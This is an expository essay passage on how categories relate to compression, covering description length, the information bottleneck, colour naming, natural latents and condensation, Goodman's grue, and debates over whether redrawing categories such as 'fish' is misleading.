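Finer categories give better predictions, so we need a reason not to keep dividing them. Description length supplies one, because it includes the bits that state the categories. The minimum description length principle says to choose the categories that make the total as small as possible:

total bits = bits to state the categories + bits to describe the objects using them

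The table applies this to a list of 100 shells. The four categories come from dividing each kind into ridged and smooth shells. The 256 categories cover every possible combination of the eight features, with one category for each.

| Categories | Bits to state the patterns | Bits per shell | Total for 100 shells | Category utility | Divided by number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
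| 2 | 16 | 4.75 | 491 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 32 | 4.75 | 507 | 2.74 | 0.69 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4.74 | 2,522 | 4 | 0.02 |

Going from two categories to four doesn't change the number of bits per shell. The new labels indicate whether a shell is ridged, but they use exactly as many extra bits as the collector would have needed to report ridges separately. The two additional patterns therefore add bits to the description without saving any. Having 256 categories saves less than 0.01 bits per shell, because the labels now carry all the information that the features did before. The collector would have to describe about 250,000 shells for this saving to make up for the bits needed to describe the extra patterns.

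Dividing a category is worthwhile if the division predicts several other features. Suppose that A shells come in two equally common varieties that differ in four features. If the collector ignores the varieties, describing those features takes one bit each. Labelling the variety takes 1 bit but shortens the description of the four features to 1.88 bits, which saves 1.12 bits per shell. Stating the extra pattern takes 8 bits, so the division shortens the total description once there are eight A shells. If the varieties differ in only two features, the division saves 0.06 bits per shell, and it takes about 130 A shells to make up for the extra pattern. A dealer who handles many shells therefore has reason to distinguish varieties that a child collecting a few on holiday can ignore, even if they are equally interested in shells.

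These numbers depend on how the collector states the patterns. If the friend already knew that the two kinds were opposites, one pattern of 8 bits would be enough, and the savings from the first three shells would offset it. The choice matters less as the list gets longer, because the collector states the patterns only once.

### Leaving out the details

So far the friend has been able to reconstruct every shell exactly. If the collector sent only "A" or "B" and the friend assumed that every shell was typical, each shell would take 1 bit instead of 4.75, but the friend would get an average of 0.8 of its eight features wrong. This is lossy compression, which saves space by giving up some accuracy. Most digital photographs use it.

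Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the minimum number of bits needed to keep errors below a chosen level. If the eight features were unrelated, like eight coin tosses, keeping errors this low would take at least about 4.25 bits per shell. The shells need only 1 bit because their features form two clusters.

Not all errors matter equally, however. In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck, a method that keeps only the information that helps to predict something of interest. For a speaker choosing words, the aim is to minimise:

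I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

I stands for mutual information. M is what the speaker has in mind, W is the word and U is what the listener wants to know about. The first term measures complexity, or how much detail the words preserve. The second measures accuracy, or how much information the words give the listener about U. β is the number of bits of complexity that one bit of accuracy is worth.

When β is 1 or less, the best vocabulary has a single word for everything. A word tells the listener about U only through what the speaker has in mind, so accuracy can never exceed complexity. As β increases, having more words becomes worthwhile, and if β increased without limit, every meaning would eventually get its own word.

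Suppose the friend wants to know a ninth feature of the shells, such as whether they float, and this feature is related to the shells' kind in the same way as the other eight. The collector has seen only those eight features and chooses a word based on them.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all shells | 0 | 0 |
| One word for each kind | 1.00 | 0.52 |
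| One word for each combination of features | 4.74 | 0.53 |

A word for each kind is better than a single word for both if β is greater than about 1.9. Compared with those two words, the 256-word vocabulary adds 3.7 bits of complexity but less than 0.01 bits of accuracy. To prefer it, someone would have to value a bit of accuracy at more than 1,000 bits of complexity. The details that the two words leave out are almost useless for predicting whether a shell floats.

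### Colour words

People can tell at least 10,000 colours apart, according to Goldstone and colleagues, but no language has that many everyday colour words. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues tested whether languages compress colours efficiently. They used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips, and similar data for English.

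To apply the information bottleneck, the researchers assumed that someone who sees a chip thinks of a small, blurry region around that colour, in a space where distance reflects how different nearby colours look to people. A vocabulary is more accurate if its words let a listener recover this region more closely. The researchers used the naming data to estimate how often people want to talk about each colour. They then calculated the highest accuracy that any vocabulary could achieve at each level of complexity and compared the real languages with this limit.

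All the languages were close to the limit. The best-fitting values of β were slightly above 1, which means that accuracy had slightly more weight than simplicity. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), a shorter companion paper, reported an average distance from the limit of 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of common colour words.

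To check whether any sensible vocabulary would come close to the limit, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language's colour system, each by shifting all the categories around the colour wheel by the same amount. In 93% of the languages, the real system had a better trade-off than every one of its variants. The boundaries between colour words are therefore better placed than they would be by chance. But the variants were all made by shifting the existing categories, so the test doesn't show that a language's system is better than every other reasonable way of dividing up colours.

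The test also risks circularity, because the researchers used the same naming data to estimate which colours people talk about and to test the theory. They reduced this problem by estimating from some languages and testing on others. They also assumed that speakers of all languages need to talk about a given colour equally often, which is unlikely. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) argues that both perception and communicative needs shape colour words.

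The theory also predicts that efficient colour words will have fuzzy boundaries, and the survey data show such boundaries. However, the researchers averaged the answers of each language's speakers. If every speaker had a sharp boundary between green and blue but put it in a slightly different place, the average would still be fuzzy. Speakers of the same language can certainly name colours differently. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the average speaker of Hadzane, a Tanzanian language, named only about half of 23 coloured tiles. Each tile received 8.1 different names on average, and the most common answer was "don't know". So even if a language's average speaker is efficient, few of its actual speakers may resemble that average.

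Averages also can't show how well a particular listener understands a particular speaker. In *The color communication game*, Brown and Lindsey (2023) studied this with 70 pairs of English speakers and 63 pairs of Somali speakers. One member of each pair named the colour of a sample, and the other chose the sample they thought the speaker meant. The listeners' choices revealed colour categories even when the researchers ignored the words and compared only the sample the speaker named with the one the listener chose.

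Unlike shells, the colours in the survey don't form separate clusters. The chips cover the hues at equal intervals, with no gap between green and blue like the one between birds and mammals. Efficient compression can therefore produce categories even where there are no clusters. The results are evidence that languages compress well, but they don't show that colour words pick out natural kinds.

*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the work to subjects with more obvious groupings. It reports that Dutch and French names for household containers are also near the theoretical limit and finds similar evidence for animal names.

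Researchers are still debating how colour words become efficient. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, examined whether this efficiency arises as people learn a language or as they use it. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) attributes it to learning and use combined, repeated over generations.

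Artificial neural networks can also develop efficient colour words. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game in which one had to tell another which colour it had seen. The networks' trade-offs between accuracy and complexity closely resembled those of human languages, but only when the networks used separate symbols, as people use separate words. Efficiency alone is therefore weak evidence of anything special about human brains. Efficient systems may still differ in their categories. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* considers how useful messages are for a task, in addition to their accuracy and complexity.

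### Compression in concept learning

People may also compress what they see when they learn new categories. In *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2024) modelled a learner who balances the number of bits used to represent examples against errors in remembering their features and predicting their category labels. The model has only two adjustable numbers, β for the importance of avoiding errors and α for the importance of labels compared with features.

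When β is low, the model represents many examples by a single average. As β increases, it uses more averages, until every example has its own. The model therefore covers both positions in the older debate about whether people remember the centre of a cluster or the individual examples.

Imel and Zaslavsky compared it with data from three well-known experiments:

| What people learned to sort | Result |
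|---|---|
| Rocket ships with four yes-or-no features | The model explained 93% of the variation in people's answers |
| Ellipses of different shapes and brightness | The model explained 82% of the variation |
| Objects in six tasks of different difficulty | The model mostly put the tasks in the right order |

The figures for the rocket ships and ellipses use whichever of three strategies the learner might use to classify new objects fit people's answers best. The researchers chose the strategy and the values of α and β after seeing those answers, so the percentages show how well the model can fit the data, not how well it predicts new results. The best fits had intermediate values of both α and β, as expected if people care about features, labels and simplicity.

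For the ellipses, two older models explained over 99% of the variation. Imel and Zaslavsky argue that their model is still better because it is simpler. They cite the AIC, a standard score where lower is better. A closer fit lowers the score, and each adjustable number adds 2 points. Their model scored 18.6, and the older ones scored 86.6 and 109.3. But a model that fits better could score 68 points worse only if it had more than 30 additional adjustable numbers. That seems too many for models of this kind, so the scores may not have been calculated in comparable ways.

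The model's main failure was on the second of the six tasks, which people find easier than the third, fourth and fifth. In that task, one category might consist of black triangles and white squares, and the other of white triangles and black squares. Half the members of each category are black and half are triangles, so knowing only an object's category doesn't help anyone guess its colour or shape, and the category utility is zero. Yet people can put the rule into a few words and learn it fairly easily.

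Corter and Gluck acknowledge that their measure does not explicitly account for how features depend on each other. Goldstone and colleagues mention Jacob Feldman's theory that people form categories with the shortest possible descriptions. If people try to shorten the membership rule as well as their descriptions of the members, that would help explain why the second task is easy.

MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) returned to the information-theoretic form of category utility in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*. They revised Cobweb to look for categories that share as much information as possible with the features of objects. The program arranges these categories in a hierarchy and uses several levels at once to make predictions.

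MacLellan and colleagues tested the program on a 1977 experiment in which people learned from flashcards which of two clubs various fictional people belonged to. The participants were best at classifying the most typical member of each club, even if they hadn't seen that person's card during training. Seeing a card ten times instead of once made people more likely to recognise it but no better at classifying it. The program reproduced both results. The researchers report that it matched or outperformed four earlier models across several classic experiments. In at least two of these experiments, they chose one of the program's settings to fit the data, though it has fewer settings than some of the other models.

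### Putting two things under one word

Compression can go too far. In *Fallacies of Compression*, Yudkowsky points out that a million-to-one map of California must show two leaves a centimetre apart as the same point. People's models of the world also have to merge many distinct things. Someone who has merged two things doesn't notice, because they seem to be one thing.

Yudkowsky's main example is the word "sound", which can mean vibrations in the air or what a person experiences on hearing them. Someone who has never separated the two will have trouble saying whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. "Consciousness" can similarly mean being awake, being aware of oneself or having subjective experiences. A researcher who discovers what keeps people awake may therefore seem to have explained consciousness in all three senses. He notes that people can also argue for a claim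 about "consciousness" in one sense and then apply the conclusion to another.

Finding the mistake is hard because it requires a new category, which checking individual facts may not reveal. Yudkowsky imagines a detective who has recorded that Carol wore red and that Carol has black hair. The detective could question either fact without suspecting that Carol has an identical twin and that each fact is about a different woman.

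A strong correlation between features within a category is one sign of such a mistake, because the category may contain two clusters. Suppose the friend has only the category "shell". Half the shells are ridged and half are striped, but 82% of the ridged ones are striped. If the friend sorts the shells into A and B, ridges and stripes are no longer correlated within either kind. Similarly, a jeweller who measured many pieces of jade would find that the denser ones also tend to be harder, because "jade" covers two minerals.

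Grouping different things into one category can be harmless. Drivers don't need a map that shows fallen leaves, and most people buying a jade ring don't need to know which of the two jade minerals it is. Grouping becomes a mistake when someone draws a conclusion that depends on the difference, such as estimating the density of one jade mineral from a piece of the other.

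## Whether efficient compression leads different minds to the same categories

People can compress the same observations about equally well in different ways. The shell collector described earlier states each shell's kind and then lists the exceptions, which takes 4.75 bits per shell. Another collector could leave out the kind and send the features in a fixed order, using the ones already sent to predict the next. The first feature takes 1 bit. The second takes 0.68, because the first predicts it correctly 82% of the time, and all eight together take 4.74 bits.

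To explain why people who compress well end up with the same categories, a theory must therefore consider the parts of a description as well as its total length. Two recent theories try to do this.

### A customer and a bartender

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

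Ray Solomonoff used this idea in the 1960s to describe an ideal predictor, which considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine two such predictors meeting as customer and bartender in a foreign bar. The customer points to someone else's unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender checks by pointing to a drawing of it on the menu, and the customer says yes. The drink that arrives is the one the customer expected.

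If the bartender had sorted drinks by strength and the customer by colour, the customer might have pointed to a blue drink and got a pink one with the same amount of alcohol. The customer got the right kind of drink, so by the earlier counting argument, the two must already have had nearly the same kinds in mind.

Suppose first that the bar serves only shots of vodka. The customer and the bartender each have a detailed record, xᵢ, of every shot i. Each looks for a summary, Λ, of what the shots have in common, and a string of remaining details, φᵢ, for each shot. A reference machine, which is the computer that runs all the programs, must be able to reproduce each record from the summary and that shot's details. Wentworth and Lorell then restate their two conditions in terms of length:

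Mediation: Λ and all the φᵢ together are about as short as any strings that reproduce all the records

Redundancy: for each shot, Λ and φᵢ together are about as short as any strings that reproduce that one record

To see what these conditions exclude, suppose each record takes at least 1,000 bits. Of these, 300 describe what all the shots share, and 700 describe details such as where the glass stands. The table compares three possible summaries of ten shots.

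| What the summary contains | Bits for all ten shots | Bits for the second shot alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 shared bits | 7,300 | 1,000 |
| Only 200 of the shared bits | 8,200 | 1,000 |
| The 300 shared bits and 50 bits about the first shot | 7,300 | 1,050 |

The second summary fails mediation, because the description of every shot has to repeat the missing 100 bits. The third fails redundancy, because details of the first shot don't help to describe the second. Only the first summary satisfies both conditions.

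The theorem is that if one summary satisfies mediation and another satisfies redundancy, a short program can compute the second from the first. The reasoning is the same as in the probabilistic theorem of Wentworth and Lorell. The first summary must contain everything that at least two records share, and the second can contain only what all the records share. If the customer's and the bartender's summaries each satisfy both conditions, a short program can compute either from the other. The program's length depends on how far the summaries are from the shortest possible, plus a term that grows only logarithmically.

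The bartender makes a new shot by combining the summary with new random details. The customer's summary contains nearly the same information, so it describes the new shot about as briefly as it described the earlier ones, and the customer isn't surprised.

### Dividing the drinks into kinds

Most bars serve more than one kind of drink, so the customer and the bartender must also agree on how to group them. Wentworth and Lorell suppose that they each look for a grouping where the drinks in each group have a summary that satisfies both conditions, and drinks in different groups have nothing in common. Two drinks have something in common if describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. For example, if each drink takes 1,000 bits to describe alone, two beers might take only 1,700 together, while a beer and a vodka would take 2,000.

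There is at most one such grouping. Suppose there are four beers, two wines and two vodkas, and we draw a line between every two drinks that have something in common. Two drinks must go in the same group if a line joins them, and in different groups otherwise, so the customer and the bartender will find the same three kinds. Choosing one of three kinds takes at most 1.6 bits, so the customer can identify a kind by pointing at a single drink.

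The argument assumes, among other things, that the customer and the bartender have both observed all the drinks and already divide the world into the same individual drinks. Wentworth and Lorell call this their "most egregious simplification". Someone who treated a tray of glasses as one object would have different records to summarise.

The bartender and the customer must also have the same background knowledge to form the same categories. All the drinks are liquids in glasses, so any two drinks have something in common unless both people already know this and leave it out of their descriptions. Suppose the bartender knows how fermentation works and the customer doesn't. The customer may group beer and wine together because of what they have in common, while the bartender, who already knows what they share, separates them.

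The required structure must also exist. If cider shared one thing with beer and another with apple brandy, but beer and apple brandy shared nothing, no grouping would satisfy the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the structure isn't guaranteed to exist in general, but hope that enough background knowledge will leave simple structures like the required one. A reviewer pointed out that their post lacks any rigorous example of such a summary, and suggested an example in which one complicated program runs on many long random inputs. The program should then be a natural latent of its outputs, though the reviewer didn't prove it.

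Wentworth and Lorell also haven't worked out whether the grouping remains unique when drinks in different groups have almost nothing in common, rather than nothing at all. The summary of each kind of drink is more robust, because any two drinks of that kind are enough to determine it. It therefore matters little if the customer and the bartender disagree about a few drinks.

Finally, the two must use the same reference machine. Even then, no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so real people could only approximate what these ideal predictors do.

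### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat proposed a second theory, condensation, in 2025. It considers how easily people can use a description to answer particular questions, rather than how short the whole description is. Abram Demski explains the theory in *Condensation* (2025) by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them using notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, and the score is the total amount of text fetched, so a lower score is better. A notebook on differential equations might have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which avoids repeating material in two notebooks.

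In a small example from Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026), a coin toss decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal probability. This makes four bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table shows how many bits the clerk must fetch under different arrangements.

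| Arrangement | To learn the first word | To learn the first two words | To learn all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook containing everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A complete notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A topic notebook tagged only for the second and third words | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| A topic notebook tagged for all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewest bits possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The single notebook compresses the information perfectly, but the clerk has to fetch all four bits to look up one word. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) describes compression as mashing information together and condensation as sorting it into droplets, so that people can answer typical questions from a small part of it.

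In the probabilistic version of the theory, the answers are random variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The latent variables tagged for an answer must together be enough to reconstruct it. The score for a set of questions is the total entropy of the latent variables tagged for any of those answers, counting only what each adds to those with more tags. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, this score equals the entropy of the answers, which is the lowest score possible.

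Eisenstat's main theorem concerns two people who have condensed the same answers. If both condensations are perfect, then for any set of questions, all of one person's notebooks whose tags include the whole set together determine the contents of the other person's corresponding notebooks, and vice versa. An approximate version covers imperfect condensations. In Kirchner's example, both people would therefore have a notebook that shows whether the topic is animals or tools.

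But individual notebooks don't always match. Suppose that, for each word, Alice writes 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw", while Bob writes 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Both sets are perfect when they include the topic notebook. If Alice wrote 0, we can tell what Bob wrote only if we also know the topic.

Gillen and Chiang's *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) shows that the agreement of natural latents is a special case where one notebook has every tag and each of the others has only one. Condensation also allows notebooks for what only some of the observations share. This partly answers the 2023 complaint that natural latents don't divide shared information into separate categories. But condensation divides information only by which questions the information helps to answer, so a gear's speed and temperature still go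 into one notebook if they bear on exactly the same questions.

Gillen and Chiang also give an example with 36 points in four clusters, where the clusters form two groups. A model with a separate variable for the centre of each cluster and each group scores well for most sets of points. A neural network that generates all the points from a single list of random numbers scores badly for most sets, especially small ones. The network might predict the points just as well, but we need the entire list to describe even one point with it.

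Perfect condensation requires every observation to reveal the value of every latent variable that contributes to it. The word "cat" alone shows that the topic is animals, but a single data point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is. Demski also notes that some information can't be condensed well even approximately. Suppose we record the results of two coin tosses and whether they match. Any two of these three facts determine the third, so together they contain only 2 bits. But no two of them have any information in common to put in a shared notebook. With a separate notebook for each fact, someone who wants all three must read 3 bits.

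In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a looser condition, which requires only that a large enough set of relevant observations reveal each latent variable. If the variables contribute to sufficiently different sets of observations, two people's variables should correspond one to one. Otherwise, it may take a few of one person's variables to work out each of the other's. Suppose two people summarise the path of someone who repeatedly steps left or right at random. Each records the walker's position at a few moments and then fills in the moments between, but they start with different moments. Several nearby positions on one person's initial list are enough to estimate each position on the other's.

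Eisenstat wants more realistic examples and says the looser condition has no clear connection to compression. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) tries to establish one.

There is little experimental evidence so far. Kirchner scored features of language models processing 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories. Features from a method that looks for rarely active features scored better than those from a standard statistical method, and both scored better than random features. On another task, remembering one of 50 words, the standard method did better. None of the methods helped with random passages from the web, perhaps because Kirchner looked for information shared between fixed word positions rather than between phrases. Kirchner had not tested the theorem's central prediction, that two sets of features with good scores will contain the same concepts.

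### Grue

Both theories must also deal with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, such as the start of 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are green, the ones first examined from 2050 on will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue.

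Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which terms a language treats as basic. In English, "green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But someone whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise".

Programs have the same problem. In an ordinary programming language, a program that always prints "green" is shorter than one that prints "green" until 2050 and "blue" afterwards. In a language with basic commands for grue and bleen, the second program can be shorter. Suppose the difference is 30 bits in each case. Solomonoff's predictor halves a program's weight for every extra bit, so it favours green by 2³⁰, or about a billion, to one with the first language, and grue by the same odds with the second. Emeralds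 examined before 2050 can't change these odds, because both programs predict them equally well.

The bartender and the customer could disagree in this way too. Suppose the bartender's machine made "beer before midnight and wine afterwards" simpler than "beer". They might agree about every drink they had seen, but if the customer ordered a beer at one in the morning, the bartender would serve wine.

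### What the invariance theorem gives

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity usually reply with the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, meaning machines that can run every possible program, there is a number c such that, for every string x:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Here K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on machine U, and K_V(x) is the same for V. The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets U run programs written for V. Putting the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program that prints x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

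If c is 1,000 bits and the shortest description of some data is 10 million bits long, changing machines changes that length by at most 0.01%. But the 30-bit difference between green and grue is also well within the 1,000 bits the theorem allows, and it is enough to reverse the prediction.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that it matters whether we choose the machines or the data first. If we choose two machines and then collect more data, the difference between the complexities they assign to it, per bit of data, shrinks towards zero. But if we choose a finite sequence first, we can find two machines that assign it complexities as far apart as we like. One of them might print the whole sequence in response to a very short command. People always have a finite amount of data, so they can't use the theorem to decide which machine's measure of simplicity to trust.

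Another reply is that predictors with different machines will eventually agree. Under suitable assumptions they almost certainly will, but Sterkenburg notes that their predictions don't converge on every sequence. Agreement may also come too late to be useful. Emeralds examined in 2050 would settle the dispute about green and grue, but someone whose language defined "grue" with the date 2100 could still disagree about emeralds examined after that. Solomonoff's predictor is also uncomputable, and Sterkenburg notes that two computable approximations to it may never converge.

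Sterkenburg doubts that the theory justifies preferring simple hypotheses at all. Solomonoff's predictor is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and the same predictors can be defined without mentioning short programs. One could argue that some machine is more natural than the others, but Sterkenburg thinks anyone who did so would seem to be arguing for a particular inductive bias.

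### How the two theories fare

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for different machines if we add the length of the interpreter to the permitted error. This helps only if the interpreter is short compared with the summary. In the vodka example, the summary is 300 bits long. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the theorem guarantees nothing useful, because a program slightly longer than 300 bits can print the bartender's summary without using the customer's. Observing more shots doesn't solve this, because the summary of vodka stays about the same length.

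Two people may well have similar "machines", since their brains and senses are similar. The interpreter might then be short enough for the theorem to explain why they agree about drinks. The theorem doesn't establish whether the interpreter would also be short for a very different mind, which is an empirical question.

The probabilistic version of condensation avoids part of the problem, because entropy doesn't depend on what people call things. "Green" and "grue" are two names for the same result when an emerald is examined before 2050, as are "green" and "bleen" when it is examined later. If two people agree on the probability of each result, translating all their records from one vocabulary to the other changes none of the scores, so both can use the same notebooks.

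But someone who expects emeralds to be grue assigns different probabilities to later results than someone who expects them to be green. Eisenstat's theorem doesn't apply to these two people, because it assumes that they assign the same probabilities to the answers. Demski also describes an algorithmic version of condensation, which measures notebooks by their length in a fixed programming language, so the choice of language matters again.

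## When the most compressive category is not the most useful one

English speakers once called dolphins fish, and biologists now group them with cows and monkeys as mammals. Grouping dolphins with salmon and sharks lets us predict that they have fins and streamlined bodies, while grouping them with mammals lets us predict that they breathe air and feed their young on milk. Both groupings shorten descriptions of animals, so people who want to compress what they know still have to decide which one to use for a given purpose.

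### Whether it is a mistake to call a whale a fish

In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a time traveller telling King Solomon that whales are not fish. A bad translator has used *dag* for "fish" and *behemah* for "mammal". Solomon replies that *dag* are finned creatures that swim in the sea and *behemah* are creatures that walk on land, whatever their genes. He only wants to know which ministry should manage whale oil, and the Ministry of Dag is the obvious choice because it is on the coast and employs sailors.

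Alexander accepts that there are facts about whether whales have hair and where they live, but denies that there is a further fact about whether they are fish. He compares categories to national borders, which can serve people's purposes well or badly but can't be factually incorrect. Turkey, for example, owned a few square metres in the middle of a Syrian village because the tomb of an Ottoman ancestor stood there. Similarly, a category of herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid because nobody has a use for it, but it wouldn't be false. Alexander's larger aim was to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with, which he argued can relieve severe distress.

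Solomon certainly uses his own word correctly. Biology also supports the traveller less than Alexander suggests when he writes that biologists settle such cases by genetics alone. A salmon is more closely related to a cow than to a shark, so any branch of the family tree that contains all the fish also contains whales, cows and people. The modern category of fish, which leaves whales out, is therefore a compromise between ancestry and way of life.

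The comparison with borders is less convincing. In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), Zack Davis points out that nobody uses a place's latitude to guess its country and then uses the country to guess its longitude. People do reason this way with categories when they see a fin and a blowhole, conclude that the animal is a dolphin, and predict that it has lungs. Davis regards a category boundary as a picture of a predictive model, so moving the boundary changes the predictions, and some predictions are worse than others. For example, about 97% of fish species lay eggs, so someone who reasons about dolphins as typical fish will wrongly predict that they lay eggs.

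Davis measures how bad a guess is by its squared error, the square of the difference between the guess and the truth. Suppose a number is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to 8. The best guess is 4.5, with an average squared error of 5.25. A hint that the number is odd or even reduces this only to 5, while a hint that it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25. Both hints supply exactly one bit, so the number of bits doesn't show how much a hint helps someone who only needs to be roughly right.

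He then imagines a factory that sorts blue, egg-shaped objects containing vanadium, which he calls bleggs, from red cubes without any, which he calls rubes. A machine with no information about an object has a squared error of 13.63. Learning the object's natural category reduces the error to 1.38. If somebody redraws the boundary so that "blegg" includes some rubes and excludes some bleggs, learning the category reduces the error only to 4.12.

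These scores depend on which features people want to predict, and Davis accepts that this choice is a matter of values. A chemist who had never heard of human beings would have no reason to group cyanide with hemlock. We call both poisons because we care about what they do to us, and a list of poisons for dogs would include chocolate. But our preferences don't determine which chemicals kill people. Once we have chosen what to predict, the data determine which groupings predict it well.

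### Choosing a category for its other rewards

People may also prefer a category because of what they gain when others use it. In Davis's factory, the engineer who programs the sorting machine has a secret stake in the supplier, which receives $2 for each blegg and $1 for each rube. If the machine counts some rubes as bleggs, the supplier earns more. When Davis adds the supplier's revenue to the score, the redrawn category now scores higher, 151.57 to 142.62. But the engineer profits only because the accounts department still assumes "blegg" has its old meaning.

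Davis compares two dishonest sellers. One delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. The other delivers the same bars with the same receipt, but uses "gold" to mean gold bars and silver bars with odd serial numbers. In each case, a third of the "gold" is silver, and a buyer who knows about both habits expects this. Davis concludes that adopting a less accurate category is equivalent to reserving the right to lie.

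One could draw the opposite conclusion from the same example. If the buyer knows exactly how the seller uses "gold", the receipt doesn't deceive him, and he can offer a lower price. He can't tell from the receipt which bars are really gold, but withholding that information isn't the same as lying. Davis's charge is fairer when the seller relies on somebody not knowing the new meaning, as the engineer does. An open redefinition can also mislead later, when the receipt reaches someone who never heard the explanation.

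There are also honest reasons to accept worse predictions. Many countries treat people as adults from the age of eighteen. A good test of judgement would probably predict better than age who can manage their own affairs, but age is easy to check, and officials can't bend it to favour their friends. Davis could reply that "adult" does predict how a court will treat a person, but it does so only because lawmakers chose the boundary first, partly for reasons other than prediction.

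Sometimes the stakes may outweigh accuracy. Davis gives the example of "meat", a word that animal-rights campaigners have a moral reason to apply even to poor substitutes and farmers have a financial reason to withhold even from good ones. In a similar conflict in the late nineteenth century, dairy farmers pushed for laws requiring margarine to be dyed pink so that nobody would mistake it for butter. Davis says that his mathematics can't determine whether taste or texture matters more in deciding what counts as meat. He also admits that he can't prove it would be wrong to stretch the word to prevent suffering. He insists only that stretching it has a downside, because a customer who orders a burger will be less sure of what they will get.

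Alexander could accept nearly all of this, because he also describes drawing a boundary as making trade-offs. He and Davis don't really disagree about dolphins either, since Davis granted in 2019 that ancient sailors had a legitimate use for a word covering everything with fins. Both think people's purposes determine which features matter, but Davis puts far more weight on the next step, in which the world determines which groupings predict those features. Neither argument settles disputes about words like "man" and "woman", where people disagree about what the words should convey.

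### Kingsnakes and coral snakes

A category can also compress well and predict most features, yet fail to predict the one that matters. In the south-eastern United States, the harmless scarlet kingsnake has red, yellow and black bands much like those of the venomous coral snake. The red bands usually touch yellow bands on a coral snake and black bands on a kingsnake.

Suppose that one banded snake in 100 is a coral snake, and a collector records eight yes-or-no features of each snake. Coral snakes differ from the others in only two of these features, whether red touches yellow and whether the snake is venomous, and they always differ in both. If the collector has a single category, "banded snake", and reports each feature separately, these two take only 0.081 bits each on average, or 0.162 bits per snake, because the answers are nearly always the same. With two categories, the label takes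 0.081 bits on average and those two features take none.

Separating the snakes therefore saves 0.081 bits per snake. Stating a second pattern takes 8 bits, as it did for the shells, so the collector needs about 100 snakes to save that much. For a collection of 50, the shortest description has one category.

Suppose somebody has to move the snakes. Using a hook adds five minutes per snake. Picking up a kingsnake by hand is safe, but picking up a coral snake that way carries a one in ten chance of a bite. A bite would take the handler out of action for 10,000 minutes, or about a week, so the expected loss is 1,000 minutes.

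| Labels on the bags | What the handler does | Minutes lost per 100 snakes |
|---|---|---|
| "Banded snake" | Picks up every snake by hand | 1,000 |
| "Banded snake" | Uses the hook for every snake | 500 |
| "Kingsnake" or "coral snake" | Uses the hook only for coral snakes | 5 |

The distinction saves a careful handler 495 minutes per 100 snakes but saves no time for a photographer who never touches them, although the number of bits is the same for both. If one banded snake in 100 instead had a pale belly and a blunt tail, separating those snakes would also save 0.081 bits per snake, but it wouldn't help the handler.

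Rate-distortion theory can account for the danger because it lets people choose how to measure errors. If we measure them in minutes lost, the two labels save 4.95 minutes per snake and use 0.081 bits, so they are worth having unless communicating one bit takes more than an hour. But someone has to specify how bad each error is, and the collector can't learn from measuring snakes how much a handler minds being bitten.

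Kingsnakes probably evolved to resemble coral snakes because predators that avoid coral snakes tend to leave similar-looking snakes alone. Davis describes the same kind of mimicry in butterflies, where a harmless species has evolved the wing markings of a toxic one. Since mimics share the visible features of a dangerous species without being dangerous themselves, mimicry systematically produces categories that describe how animals look but are a poor guide to whether they are safe.

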